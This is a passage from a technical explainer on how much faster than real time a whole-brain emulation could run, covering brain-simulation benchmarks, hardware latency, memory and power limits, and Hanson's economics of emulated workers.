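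The simulation represents each of its 86 billion neurons as a single voltage. It has 47.8 trillion synapses, a little over a quarter of the number in a real brain, and according to Golosio and colleagues, the program doesn't store them individually. Lu and colleagues use a time step of one millisecond, ten times longer than the benchmark's, and leave out all learning and the delays between neurons. Each of these choices makes the simulation faster. In a related paper, *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), the same group wrote that no existing technology could run a nearly complete human brain with realistic structure faster than real time.

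Unlike the other models, this one is based on a particular person. Lu and colleagues used MRI scans of a member of their team, which divide the brain into about 24,000 small cubes, each containing an average of 3.6 million simulated neurons. The scans can't show individual neurons or synapses, so the program assigns connections at random, in proportions that fit the scans. After the researchers tuned it, the model reproduced the person's resting brain activity, measured through blood oxygen, with a correlation of 0.93.

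They also used the model to predict how pleasant a volunteer would find a series of pictures, and the predictions correlated with the volunteer's ratings at 0.575. The simulation was less like a mind than this suggests, because it never received the pictures. The researchers worked out from the volunteer's brain scans what signals the visual cortex should be carrying, fed those signals into the simulation, and used a separate statistical model to predict the ratings from the resulting activity. By the standard of the diary example, this is still simulation, since many different brains would fit the same scans.

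Larger machines may soon allow a more realistic attempt. Futurism's *Computer Brain* reports on a plan to simulate a network the size of the human cortex, with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, on JUPITER, a new European supercomputer in Germany. The figures match a projection by Golosio and colleagues, who ran networks on up to 1,024 graphics chips of another supercomputer. For anything larger they used dry runs, in which a few chips built their share of the network. Dry runs can show that a network will fit in memory, but not how fast it will run, because they don't simulate any activity.

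### Circuits that are fast by construction

BrainScaleS, a family of machines from Heidelberg, has reached speeds far beyond all of these because each of its neurons is an analogue circuit. The circuit's voltage physically follows the neuron's equation, so the machines don't have to calculate it.

In such a circuit $\tau$ is a capacitance divided by a conductance, and the designers can choose both. Suppose they make $\tau$ smaller by a factor $s$:

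$$\frac{\tau}{s}\, \frac{dV}{dt} = -(V - E) + R\,I$$

If $t' = s\,t$, this becomes the original equation with $t'$ in place of $t$, so the voltage follows the same curve $s$ times faster. A living neuron's $\tau$ is around ten milliseconds, so a circuit with a $\tau$ of one microsecond runs at 10,000 times real time. The designers must also shrink the synapses' time constants by the same factor, so that spikes and voltages keep the same relative timing.

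The first version, BrainScaleS-1, runs at a speed factor of 10,000. It fits 196,000 neuron circuits and 43 million synapses onto a single silicon wafer, which is only about 220 synapses per circuit. To give a neuron more inputs, engineers have to join several circuits together, which leaves fewer neurons. At the natural 3,900 synapses per neuron, the wafer has enough synapses for about 11,000 neurons, so researchers had to scale down the Potjans-Diesmann model to run it there and replace its synapses with the kind the hardware provides. Analogue chips are also imprecise, because no two circuits are manufactured exactly alike and their neurons therefore differ unintentionally.

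The newer BrainScaleS-2 has 131,072 synapses on each chip, and Schöfmann and colleagues calculate that the full patch of cortex would need more than 2,000 chips. A human brain's synapses would fill about four million of the older wafers. Spikes would have to travel between those wafers in a ten-thousandth of the time they take in a brain.

### Speed and size together

| Network | Year | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Hardware | Speed factor |
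|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain, simplified | 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | One voltage | 14,012 graphics chips | 0.008–0.015 |
| Mouse cortex | 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | Hundreds of compartments | Fugaku | 0.03 |
| Macaque visual cortex | 2025 | 4.13 million | 24.2 billion | One voltage | 32 graphics chips | 0.067 |
| Patch of cortex | 2018 | 77,000 | 300 million | One voltage | SpiNNaker | 0.05 |
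| Same | 2018 | Same | Same | Same | 12 servers | 0.41 |
| Same | 2018 | Same | Same | Same | 1 graphics chip | 0.54 |
| Same | 2019 | Same | Same | Same | SpiNNaker, new software | 1 |
| Same | 2021 | Same | Same | Same | 1 graphics chip | 1.4 |
| Same | 2022 | Same | Same | Same | 2 servers | 1.9 |
| Same | 2022 | Same | Same | Same | INC-3000 | 4 |
| Same | 2023 | Same | Same | Same | 1 graphics chip | 3.7 |
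| Same | 2023 | Same | Same | Same | neuroAIx, 35 FPGA boards | 20 |
| Same | 2026 | Same | Same | Same | 4 Graphcore chips | 22.7 |
| Patch of cortex, scaled down | 2025 | Under 77,000 | At most 43 million | Analogue circuit | BrainScaleS-1 wafer | 10,000 |

Every simulation here that runs faster than real time has fewer than 100,000 neurons, all of them simple. The human-scale simulation would have to run about 6,500 times faster to reach a speed factor of 100, even without the synapses, compartments and learning it lacks.

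A machine that can run a huge network slowly can't necessarily run a small one very fast. At its best speed, Lu's machine simulates 1.3 billion neuron-seconds of activity per clock second. If size and speed were interchangeable, it could run the 77,000 neurons of the cortical patch at 17,000 times real time. The patch has seven times as many synapses per neuron and needs ten times as many time steps, which lowers the figure to about 250 times real time. No digital computer has come near that speed on the patch. Adding chips can even slow the simulation down. When Schöfmann and colleagues ran the patch on eight Graphcore chips instead of four, its speed fell from 22.7 to 15.6 times real time.

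## What limits the speed of a single emulation

Adding chips can speed up a brain simulation only to a point. With enough circuits, a computer could update every neuron at the same time, but it can't begin the next time step until it has finished the current one, because each step starts from the state the last one produced.

*There is plenty of time at the bottom* (Sandberg, 2018) describes this kind of limit in terms of a task's critical path, the longest chain of operations in which each needs the result of the one before. Adding $N$ numbers has a short critical path. One processor needs about $N$ steps, but $N$ processors need only about $\log_2 N$, because they can add the numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on. Parallel circuits could sum the signals from a neuron's 2,000 synapses in 11 rounds. But extra processors don't help predict the paths of three bodies that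 attract one another, because every position depends on the previous ones.

Running a brain model forward in time is like simulating three bodies moving under each other's gravity, in that each step starts from the result of the previous one, so the steps must be computed in order. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds, a subjective century takes about 32 trillion steps.

### What has to fit into one step

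At a speed factor of $N$, the computer has $100/N$ microseconds for each step. At a factor of 100, that is one microsecond, in which light travels about 200 metres through optical fibre, roughly the length of a large data centre. The computer has to update the neurons, send their spikes to other chips and apply them to the right synapses within that microsecond.

A machine of 20,000 H100s might hold a five-compartment brain if its weakest synapses are deleted. Each chip then simulates 4.3 million neurons. At 345 operations per neuron, one step takes about 1.5 billion operations per chip. An H100 working at reduced precision performs about $1.3 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second, so updating the neurons takes 11 microseconds.

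At five times real time, a step can last at most 20 microseconds. The neurons need 11 of those, which leaves 9 for the spikes. At ten times real time, a step can last at most 10 microseconds, which is too short for the neurons alone. By this calculation, the machine could reach about five times real time but not ten.

Even five times real time is probably optimistic, because the chips also have to fetch the synapses from memory. A graphics chip reads memory in blocks of at least 32 bytes and has to write the changed block back, so each spike moves about 64 bytes per synapse. If half of the 170 trillion synapses survive the deletion and each receives one spike per second, the chips have to move 5.4 petabytes for every second of modelled time. In theory 20,000 H100s can move 60 petabytes per second, but they might achieve only 10 to 30 per cent of that, or 6 to 18 petabytes per second, when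 the data are scattered across memory. That lowers the ceiling to between one and three times real time.

Measurements on existing simulators support this. *Routing brain traffic through the von Neumann bottleneck* (2021) cites tests on large networks of simple neurons in which the main obstacle to further speed was delivering spikes to their targets inside each machine's memory, rather than updating the neurons or the network between machines. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis of both simple and detailed neurons that identified memory bandwidth and the latency of the connections between machines as key bottlenecks for every type.

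### Why more chips bring more waiting

If each chip has fewer neurons to look after, it finishes its share of a step sooner. Write $h$ for the modelled length of a step, $c$ for the clock time a chip spends computing it, and $L$ for the clock time that the chips then need to exchange spikes. The speed factor is

$$s = \frac{h}{c + L}$$

Doubling the number of chips halves $c$ at best. It does not reduce $L$, and may increase it, because a larger machine has longer cables and more destinations. This is an example of Amdahl's law, the rule that the part of a task that cannot be sped up limits the speed-up of the whole.

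A recent simulation of 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen, gives some idea of the size of $L$. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports a measured latency of 1.07 microseconds for a single hop between LineShine's machines. Even if every chip computed its share of a step instantly and every spike needed only one hop, exchanging spikes after each 0.1-millisecond step would limit the simulation to 93 times real time. Spikes in a machine of that size often need several hops, and the software that handles them also takes time. If an exchange takes five microseconds, the limit falls to 20 times real time.

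Spike messages are also too small to use these networks efficiently. In the simulation by Feng and colleagues, the average message holds 357 bytes and has to reach nearly 19,000 other processes. Network links come close to full speed only with packets of several thousand bytes, so messages of this size would use about 4 per cent of a link's capacity. The program therefore bundles messages heading in the same direction and passes them from machine to machine. This makes better use of the links, but every extra hop adds latency.

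LineShine sustained 24 million billion operations per second during the simulation, only about one per cent of the theoretical peak of the 18,432 machines involved.

Feng and colleagues also spread a network of fixed size over more machines and got 94 per cent of the ideal speed-up. A brain simulation can evidently gain a lot from extra hardware while each machine still has plenty to compute. But each machine in their full network has 4.7 million neurons, about as many as each H100 in the example above, and an emulation at 100 times real time would need to put far fewer neurons on each machine.

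### Using the brain's own delays

Chips don't necessarily have to exchange spikes after every step, because signals take time to cross a living brain too. Nerve fibres carry them at 0.5 to 120 metres per second. At 10 metres per second, a spike takes one millisecond to travel a centimetre, and it can't affect the neuron at the other end until it arrives.

*Using ODE waveform-relaxation methods to efficiently include gap junctions* (2021) gives the exact rule. If $d_{ij}$ is the delay on the connection between neurons $i$ and $j$, the neurons don't influence each other for the length of the shortest delay in the network,

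$$d_{\min} = \min_{i,j}\,(d_{ij})$$

A simulator can run every neuron forward by that amount and only then exchange the spikes. Each chip puts the spikes it receives into a buffer, which holds them until the rest of their delay has passed. The result is the same as if the chips had communicated after every step, but they now share the cost of one exchange among $d_{\min}/h$ steps:

$$s = \frac{h}{c + L\,h/d_{\min}}$$

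At a speed factor of 100, a one-millisecond delay lasts 10 microseconds by the clock, and a ten-millisecond delay lasts 100 microseconds. If an exchange takes five microseconds, it adds 0.5 microseconds to each step with the one-millisecond delay and 0.05 microseconds with the ten-millisecond delay. Communication would then limit the emulation to 200 times real time in the first case and 2,000 times in the second, instead of 20.

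Light also gets further in the time available:

| Speed factor | Clock time for a 0.1 ms step | Clock time for a 1 ms delay | Distance light covers in fibre during that delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 microseconds | 1 millisecond | 200 km |
| 10 | 10 microseconds | 100 microseconds | 20 km |
| 100 | 1 microsecond | 10 microseconds | 2 km |
| 10,000 | 10 nanoseconds | 100 nanoseconds | 20 m |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 nanoseconds | 1 nanosecond | 20 cm |

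So the speed of light allows a machine the size of a data centre to run at 100 times real time, but not at a million times.

In the simple version of this method, however, the shortest delay between machines determines how often they must all exchange spikes. Delays in Feng and colleagues' model average 76 steps and range from one to 354. If even a single one-step connection runs between two machines, the simple version has to exchange spikes after every step. Their program handles this by sorting spikes by deadline, sending the urgent ones immediately and using the remaining capacity to send others early. Keeping neighbouring neurons on the same chip would also help, because short delays occur mostly between neurons that are close together. The connections between chips would then mostly have long delays, which leave more time to deliver spikes.

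The method also assumes that neurons influence each other only through spikes. Some are also joined by gap junctions, tiny channels that let current flow continuously between cells, without the delay the method relies on. *Integration of continuous-time dynamics in a spiking neural network simulator* (2016) describes two ways to handle these continuous signals. Machines can exchange them after every step, or they can simulate a whole delay interval using guessed values, exchange the results, and repeat the interval until the results stop changing. The second way requires fewer messages but multiplies the computing. Gap junctions may not slow emulation much, because the cells they join touch each other and could usually share a chip. Zanichelli and colleagues list them among the features that researchers still don't know the importance of for a faithful emulation.

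### A hundred times real time on today's chips

The brain's delays do little to speed up the machine of 20,000 H100s, because most of its time goes to computing and memory. Updating the neurons takes 11 microseconds per step, so the machine couldn't exceed nine times real time even if communication were instantaneous.

If the shortest delay between chips is one millisecond and each exchange takes five microseconds, an emulation running 100 times faster than a person has half of each one-microsecond step left for computing. The arithmetic then requires about 460,000 H100s, or perhaps half that if they can compute while messages are on their way. Moving the synapses in and out of memory requires more, somewhere between 600,000 and 1.8 million.

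In a machine of a million chips, each chip would simulate 86,000 neurons. The patch of cortex that neuroscientists use as a speed test has about as many, so their results offer a check on the calculation. The fastest run on a single graphics chip reached 3.7 times real time, with much simpler neurons and no learning. To reach a hundred times real time, each chip in the million-chip machine would have to run a more demanding simulation 27 times faster than that. In theory, a chip has the arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth to do this, but nobody has come close to using that much of a chip's capacity on a spiking network.

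Longer time steps, like the one-millisecond steps in Lu and colleagues' simulation, would give the computer more time to compute each step. But a spike lasts only about a millisecond, and a model of the ion currents that produce it needs several steps to follow its shape. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that even with simpler neurons, the behaviour of one popular model can change with the length of the step. Delays must also be a whole number of steps, so a one-millisecond step can't represent a delay of half a millisecond.

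A program can avoid some of these problems by using short steps only while a neuron's voltage is changing quickly. This reduces the number of updates but not the number of spikes, and delivering spikes is most of the work.

Chips that keep their data next to the processing circuits, like those Schöfmann and colleagues used, directly address the spike problem, but such memory takes up a lot of room. At the density of their four-chip machine, a human brain's synapses would fill about 2.3 million chips. Denser memory would mean fewer chips and shorter cables.

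### The case for thousands or millions

*Scales*, a chapter of Hanson's *The Age of Em*, argues that emulations could feasibly run far faster, at least a million times the speed of people. Real neurons usually take at least 20 milliseconds to react, while the fastest electronic circuits can switch in 1.5 trillionths of a second. If a parallel program could compute one neuron's firing in 10,000 cycles of such a circuit, it would finish in 15 nanoseconds, about 1.3 million times faster than the neuron.

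Hanson makes a similar estimate for signals, which travel on circuit boards at about half the speed of light, one million to 300 million times faster than in nerve fibres. An emulation's signals would arrive that much sooner if its hardware were the size of a brain. A data centre 200 metres long is about 1,300 times longer than a brain, which reduces the lower figure to roughly a thousand. Hanson adds that the fastest circuits are worth using only if energy and cooling are cheap enough.

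*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about the dangers of artificial intelligence, gives an estimate of a 10,000-fold speed-up. It makes the same comparison as Moravec: transistors switch billions of times per second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times per second. Even if it took 1,000 transistor operations, one after another, to do the work of one spike, a machine could complete 10,000 such sequences in the time a neuron takes to fire once.

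The supplement's figure is for how fast human-style thinking could be in principle, and isn't a prediction about simulating real neurons in detail. It covers passing on a spike but not calculating whether to fire. The supplement judges it unlikely that the shortest possible chain of operations for that calculation would be much longer than a thousand. The supplement also acknowledges that the simplest version of such a machine, with every rule built into its wiring, could not learn.

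These estimates differ from the 20,000-chip machine's ceiling by factors of a thousand to a hundred thousand or more, but they don't rely on wildly optimistic assumptions about how much computation a neuron needs. In 20 milliseconds, a simulation with 0.1-millisecond steps updates each neuron 200 times, so Hanson's 10,000 cycles allow 50 cycles per update. The five-compartment model needs 345 operations per update, but circuits could calculate the five compartments in parallel, so a critical path of around 50 operations is plausible.

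Most of the difference comes from how much of the calculation happens in parallel. Hanson and the supplement both describe hypothetical circuits that work on all the neurons at once. An H100 has about 17,000 arithmetic units for its 4.3 million neurons, so each unit has to handle about 250 neurons in turn and do most of each neuron's 345 operations one after another. As a result, a step takes about 22,000 cycles instead of 50, which accounts for a factor of about 440 in the difference.

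A further factor of about 330 in Hanson's figure comes from his use of the switching time of the fastest single transistors. A complete chip runs much more slowly because a signal must pass through many transistors and the wires between them in each cycle. An H100 completes just under two billion cycles per second, or about one every half nanosecond. Hanson's method gives about 4,000 times real time if every neuron has its own circuit running at that clock speed. The supplement already assumes ordinary clock speeds, so nearly all of its gap comes from the dedicated circuits and the short calculation it allows for each spike.

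BrainScaleS uses dedicated circuits to run 10,000 times faster than biology, but such circuits take up a lot of space. Giving each of 86 billion neurons its own arithmetic unit would take about five million chips at the density of an H100. Simpler, purpose-built units could be much smaller, but each would still need fast access to about 2,000 synapses, which must be able to change for the emulation to learn. Machines with millions of chips also spread over a larger area, and at a speed-up of 4,000, a delay of one millisecond in the brain leaves a signal time to cover only 50 metres of fibre.

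### How quickly the limits are moving

Sandberg expects computing to improve enormously. Price curves like those in his emulation model gave a median forecast of about twenty further orders of magnitude in the operations per second that a dollar buys, and a 95 per cent chance of at least a 100,000-fold gain. But cheaper operations help a single emulation only if they happen when and where it needs them. A thousand cheap chips can raise the number of operations per second that a dollar buys without any one chip finishing a calculation sooner.

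For single emulations, other measures are more informative. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the peak arithmetic speed of hardware has grown about threefold every two years over recent decades. Memory bandwidth has grown by a factor of 1.6 and the bandwidth of connections between chips by 1.4. If a quantity grows by a factor $g$ every two years, a hundredfold gain takes

$$T = 2\,\frac{\ln 100}{\ln g} \text{ years}$$

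| | Growth every two years | Time for a hundredfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Peak arithmetic | 3× | 8 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6× | 20 years |
| Bandwidth between chips | 1.4× | 27 years |

An emulation that started at real-time speed would take about two decades to become 100 times faster if memory bandwidth were its only constraint, and nearly three decades if the only constraint were the connections between processors. Arithmetic capacity improves fastest, but it is the resource a brain model is least likely to lack.

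Better software could shorten these waits. Sandberg cites research suggesting that better algorithms have often contributed 50 to 100 per cent as much as better hardware. If the two contributed equally here, the waits would halve, to about 4, 10 and 14 years. Skipping idle synapses is one large software improvement, but the estimate of one to three times real time already includes it, and nobody can count on finding another.

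Memory capacity has grown more slowly than arithmetic speed, which partly helps emulations run faster. Japan's Earth Simulator had 10 terabytes of memory in 2004 and a peak speed of 41 trillion operations per second. Twenty years later, the American supercomputer El Capitan had 540 times the memory and more than 42,000 times the speed, or nearly 80 times as much arithmetic for each byte. Its 5.4 petabytes match the estimate for a five-compartment brain that can learn. If the size of the machine is set by the memory needed to hold the synapses, this extra arithmetic makes the calculation of each step faster without a larger machine. Whether the synapse data can reach the arithmetic units in time still depends on bandwidth.

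None of these trends measures latency. Bandwidth is the amount of data that arrives per second, and latency is the delay before the first data arrives. Engineers can raise bandwidth by laying more cables side by side, but that doesn't make any signal arrive sooner.

Memory latency has improved much more slowly. Data from main memory took about 50 to 100 nanoseconds to reach a processor twenty years ago, and it takes about as long now. It takes several times longer to reach a graphics chip, because designers of those chips favour bandwidth. At 100 times real time, a graphics chip has time for only a few fetches one after another in each step, so its program has to request thousands of items at once and keep working while they arrive.

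Clock speeds, which determine how quickly a chip can complete a chain of dependent operations, have almost stopped rising. The first desktop processors to reach three billion cycles per second went on sale in 2002, and the fastest now run at about six billion. At that rate, roughly one doubling every twenty years, a hundredfold gain would take well over a century.

Sandberg points out that communication has essentially reached its physical limit, because signals in the fibre between machines already travel at about 70 per cent of the speed of light. The rest of the delay comes from switches and adapters, which engineers can still improve. Fifty metres of fibre would account for only a quarter of a microsecond of LineShine's 1.07-microsecond hop. Once the switches and adapters are as fast as they can be, the only way to make signals arrive sooner is to move the parts closer together.

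### Power and heat

Clock speeds stalled mainly because of heat. To switch a transistor, a chip has to charge or discharge its tiny capacitance $C$ at a voltage $V$, which costs an amount of energy proportional to $CV^2$. If the chip does this $f$ times per second, its power is

$$P \propto C V^2 f$$

Transistors switch faster at a higher voltage. Over a limited range, the voltage has to rise roughly in proportion to the frequency $f$, so the energy per operation grows with $f^2$ and the power with $f^3$. A chip that runs twice as fast uses about four times the energy for each operation and gives off about eight times the heat.

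For decades manufacturers avoided this problem because each generation of smaller transistors worked at a lower voltage. By about 2005 they could not lower the voltage much further without too much current leaking through transistors that were supposed to be off. Since then they have used most of their extra transistors to do more operations in parallel, so the peak rate of arithmetic has kept growing while clock speeds have barely risen.

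The same rule makes raising the clock speed alone an impractical way to speed up an emulation. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 20,000 of them draw 14 megawatts before counting the network and the cooling. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, 700,000 times less. Raising the machine's arithmetic ceiling from nine to 100 times real time through clock speed alone would require 11 times the frequency. If the rule held that far, the machine would draw about 19 gigawatts, but the chips would melt long before that. A million chips at their ordinary speed would draw 700 megawatts, most of the output of a typical nuclear reactor, but the heat would spread over a large site.

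Spreading the hardware out to shed heat works only at moderate speeds. A faster emulation needs a smaller machine, or its signals arrive late, and a smaller machine has less surface to release heat. If hardware used no more energy per thought than a brain does, an emulation running 100 times faster than a person would draw 2 kilowatts, about as much as an electric kettle, and could occupy a whole room or building. At a factor of 10,000 it would draw 200 kilowatts. At Hanson's factor of a million it would draw 20 megawatts, enough to boil away nearly eight litres of cold water every second. A signal delay of one millisecond in the brain would also have to shrink to a nanosecond, which would limit the machine to about 20 centimetres across. Hardware for such speeds would have to be far more efficient than a brain, even though faster switching tends to increase the energy each operation uses.

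The ultimate limits are a long way beyond any of this. Sandberg reviews a result in quantum physics, the Margolus–Levitin limit, which says that a system with average energy $E$ can't change into a fully distinguishable state in less than

$$t = \frac{\pi\hbar}{2E}$$

where $\hbar$ is the reduced Planck constant. Faster changes need more energy. Above about $10^{15}$ changes per second, the energy involved exceeds that of the bonds between atoms, and a computer made of ordinary matter starts to break up. Sandberg puts current computers about five orders of magnitude below that rate. He also quotes a theoretical maximum for a one-kilogram, one-litre computer of about $5 \times 10^{50}$ operations per second, though its matter would resemble a black hole or a small piece of the Big Bang.

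As circuits get faster, the distance signals must travel limits them well before switching speed does. Light travels about 30 centimetres through empty space in a nanosecond, and 300 nanometres, less than the width of a bacterium, in a millionth of a nanosecond. A circuit with a cycle that short could use only information from its immediate surroundings during each cycle, and would have to wait many cycles for a signal from the other side of even a very small brain.

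## What speed would cost and who would pay for it

A machine with a million chips might run one emulation at 100 times real time. Hanson argues that over a very wide range of speeds, the price of running an emulation rises only in proportion to its speed, so an hour of thinking, as the emulation experiences it, costs about the same at any speed in that range.

### The price of a subjective hour

*Time flies when robots rule the earth* (Grace, 2015), a post for the research group AI Impacts, sets out Hanson's reasoning. An emulation's two main costs are computing and memory. Running it twice as fast takes about twice as much computing power but no more memory, because the contents of its brain take up the same space at any speed. Its owner has to pay for that memory for each hour of calendar time.

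Write $c$ for the computing cost of one subjective hour, $m$ for the cost of holding the brain in memory for one clock hour, and $s$ for the speed factor. In one clock hour the emulation lives $s$ subjective hours and costs $cs + m$. Dividing by $s$ gives

$$\text{cost per subjective hour} = c + \frac{m}{s}$$

Suppose computing costs \$100 per subjective hour and memory costs \$1 per clock hour. An emulation running in real time then costs \$101 per subjective hour. At a speed factor of 0.01, a subjective hour takes 100 clock hours, so memory costs as much as computing and the total is \$200. At 0.001, the total is \$1,100. Running at 100 times real time saves only 99 cents per subjective hour compared with real time. Slow running therefore wastes memory, but the cost barely changes above a certain speed.

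The two costs are equal when $s = m/c$. Below that speed, slowing down further soon stops saving much money, so Hanson takes it as the slowest speed at which anyone would bother to run an emulation. Using prices at the time and estimates of the brain's computing and storage, he put this speed between a hundred-trillionth and a millionth of human speed, with a middle estimate of one ten-billionth. At the middle estimate, one second of thought takes about 300 years. Grace calculates that someone who had lived that slowly since the beginning of the universe would have experienced about a year.

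### The top cheap speed

The cost per unit of speed must eventually rise, because at some point extra parallel hardware stops helping. In *Scales*, Hanson uses the term "top cheap" speed for the highest speed at which cost is still nearly proportional to speed. He estimates it at a million times human speed.

The limits on a single emulation give an idea of how the cost climbs. Suppose the chips have to stop and exchange spikes during every step, and let $s_{\max}$ be the speed at which the exchange alone would fill the whole step. At a speed of $s$, the chips have only a fraction $1 - s/s_{\max}$ of each step left for computing. The machine needs correspondingly more of them, so the formula becomes

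$$\text{cost per subjective hour} = \frac{c}{1 - s/s_{\max}} + \frac{m}{s}$$

If an exchange takes five microseconds and the shortest delay between chips is one millisecond, $s_{\max}$ is 200. Computing then costs 5 per cent more per subjective hour at 10 times real time, twice as much at 100, four times as much at 150 and twenty times as much at 190. The machine could not reach 200 at any price. Its top cheap speed is a few tens of times real time, far below Hanson's million, which assumes much faster circuits in a machine about the size of a brain. This is a simple model, and chips that keep computing while their messages are on the way would do better.

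### What an emulation would cost on today's chips

Renting an H100 costs about two dollars an hour. If a brain emulation with five compartments per neuron and its weakest synapses removed fits on 20,000 of these chips, running it costs about \$40,000 per clock hour. Estimates of the number of chips range from 10,000 to 40,000, so the cost could be anywhere from \$20,000 to \$80,000.

The machine costs the same per hour at every speed it can reach, because memory determines how many chips it needs and each chip's processors come with its memory. In Hanson's formula, $m$ is \$40,000 and $c$ is close to zero. A subjective hour therefore costs \$40,000 at real-time speed and \$8,000 at five times that speed. A senior professional costs about \$200 an hour, so the emulation is 40 to 200 times more expensive. Even 40 times may be too low, because moving the synapse data probably limits the machine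 to between one and three times real time. At three times real time, a subjective hour costs about \$13,000.

On this hardware nobody would want a slow emulation. At a tenth of real time, a subjective hour would cost \$400,000. Hanson's extremely slow emulations make sense only if memory is very cheap compared with computing, as it is when the brain sits on ordinary disks, or when each neuron takes vastly more computing than the five-compartment model allows. But a disk can hold a paused emulation even if it can't run one. Cloud storage costs around \$20 per terabyte per month, so a brain of 5.4 petabytes would cost about \$150 an hour to store. An owner who wanted an emulation to live one hour in every thousand could run it in real time for that hour and store it for the rest, for about \$190,000. Running it continuously at a thousandth of real time would cost \$40 million for the same hour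 of thought. (This ignores the time it takes to load a brain from storage.)

Higher speeds need more chips. At 100 times real time, moving the synapses in and out of memory would take an estimated 600,000 to 1.8 million H100s, at a cost of \$1.2 million to \$3.6 million per clock hour. Each clock hour would contain 100 subjective hours, so each subjective hour would cost \$12,000 to \$36,000. That is within the range for the smaller machine. By this estimate, Hanson's flat region extends to about 100 times real time even on today's chips, though nobody has built such a machine to test this.

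### The price of centuries in a year

A hundred copies running at 100 times real time for a year would live

$$100 \times 100 \times 8{,}760 = 87.6 \text{ million subjective hours}$$

At \$8,000 to \$40,000 an hour, the copies would cost between \$0.7 trillion and \$3.5 trillion. These totals are only illustrative, because they apply prices worked out for one to five times human speed to copies running at 100 times. Enough chips would also be hard to find. The copies would need 60 million to 180 million H100s, and *AI 2027* forecasts that the world's whole stock of AI chips will be equivalent to about 40 million H100s by the end of 2026.

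People would do the work for far less. Employing 10,000 people for a year to match the copies' 10,000 person-years would cost \$4 billion, at 2,000 hours each and \$200 an hour. An employee works fewer hours in a year than an emulation experiences, but the emulation's hours include nights and rest. If emulations work 12 hours per subjective day, as *The Age of Em* suggests they might, each working hour costs twice as much as a subjective hour. Running an emulation's sleep at high speed would return it to work sooner, but each hour of sleep would cost the same.

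For an emulation to cost \$100 per subjective hour, the price would have to fall 80-fold from \$8,000, or 400-fold from \$40,000. That takes 6.3 or 8.6 halvings. The time this needs depends on which trend one follows:

| Time for the price to halve | From \$8,000 to \$100 | From \$40,000 to \$100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years (Moravec's trend) | 13 years | 17 years |
| 3 years (memory bandwidth) | 19 years | 26 years |
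| 4 years (a slower trend) | 25 years | 35 years |

The middle row is based on the growth in memory bandwidth that Zanichelli and colleagues report, with chip prices held constant. It is probably the best guide of the three for a brain model. At \$100 an hour, the hundred copies would cost \$8.8 billion for the year, which a large company or a government could afford.

Cheaper chips alone would not be enough. The 20,000 H100s draw 14 megawatts, and at ten cents per kilowatt-hour the electricity costs \$1,400 per clock hour. That is \$280 per subjective hour if the emulation runs at five times real time, and \$1,400 if it runs in real time. Even with free chips, the machine would have to become 3 to 14 times more efficient. Hanson expects later emulations to run on reversible hardware, which avoids much of the energy loss of ordinary circuits. Even then, he expects their owners to spend about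 as much on energy and cooling as on renting the hardware.

### Why Hanson expects a factor of 1,000

Hanson assumes that emulations will become cheap enough to take over most jobs. Competition between copies would then push wages down to within about a factor of four of the cost of buying and running the hardware. In the book's *Introduction*, he puts the typical emulation near 1,000 times human speed. In a later chapter, *Variations*, he expects the first emulations to run near human speed. Most would soon move to a common speed within a factor of four of 1,000 times human speed, or between 250 and 4,000 times.

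If an hour of subjective time costs the same at any speed up to a million times human speed, it is unclear why employers would stop at 1,000 times. Faster emulations also need less memory for the same amount of subjective time. Sixteen emulations running at 16 times human speed experience as many hours as 256 running at human speed, but need a sixteenth of the memory.

Part of Hanson's answer is that emulations have to talk to each other. At a speed factor of 1,000, two of them can be 15 kilometres apart and still meet in virtual reality without noticing a delay. Light makes the round trip in a tenth of a millisecond, which they experience as a tenth of a second, about human reaction time. At a factor of a million, the distance shrinks to 15 metres. The fastest emulations would have to crowd together on expensive central sites or put up with slow replies from almost everyone. Hanson expects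 typical speeds to fall slowly as cities grow and signals take longer to cross them.

One reason not to run emulations much slower than 1,000 times human speed is that they would have to retrain mid-career. Hanson thinks an economy of emulations could double in size about every month, because factories could produce workers as fast as they produce machines. On The Jim Rutt Show, a podcast, he says that at 1,000 times human speed an emulation experiences about a century in that month (more exactly, 83 years) and then needs to retire. A slower emulation would still be in the middle of its career when its job changed.

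The figure of 1,000 therefore depends heavily on the economy doubling every month. Today's world economy takes about 15 years to double, and an emulation would need to run only about 7 times faster than a person to fit a century-long career into that time. Emulations that cost thousands of dollars an hour would not produce the growth Hanson describes, because hardly anyone would employ them.

He also expects emulations to run at different speeds. Managers and software engineers would run faster than other workers, because a fast mind can coordinate more tasks. An emulation that controlled a machine would gain little from thinking much faster than the machine could respond.

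### Speed or more copies

As long as the cost per subjective hour doesn't rise with speed, a buyer pays almost nothing extra for a faster run. A project that takes one mind a subjective century, or 876,000 hours, costs the same at 100 times real time as at 10, because the faster run needs ten times as much hardware for a tenth of the time. Above the speed where the hourly cost starts to rise, or when many copies could share the job on cheaper, slower machines, the buyer has to decide how much an earlier finish is worth.

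Discussing computing in general, Sandberg passes on Bostrom's argument that the value of making a discovery is the value of having the solution earlier than we otherwise would, which is usually less than the value of the solution itself. For the century-long project, going from 10 to 100 times real time cuts the wait from ten years to one. Going from 100 to 1,000 times cuts it by less than eleven months more. If each year saved is worth \$1 billion, the first increase is worth \$9 billion and the second only \$0.9 billion.

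In a race, a small lead can bring a large reward. Financial traders react within milliseconds because the first to respond takes most of the profit, and Sandberg cites claims that a one-millisecond advantage is worth hundreds of millions to billions of dollars. Competitors normally stop buying speed when the next gain would cost more than it earns, but when the winner takes everything, it can make sense to go past that point until slower rivals have left the market. Races are therefore the most likely reason to run an emulation above its top cheap speed.

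A deadline has a similar effect, because some results are worthless if they come late. Sandberg's example is a weather forecast, which is useless if a computer takes years to calculate it but valuable if it takes hours. An emulated scientist who needed five subjective years to find a treatment during a one-year epidemic would need a speed factor of at least 5 to find it before the epidemic ended.

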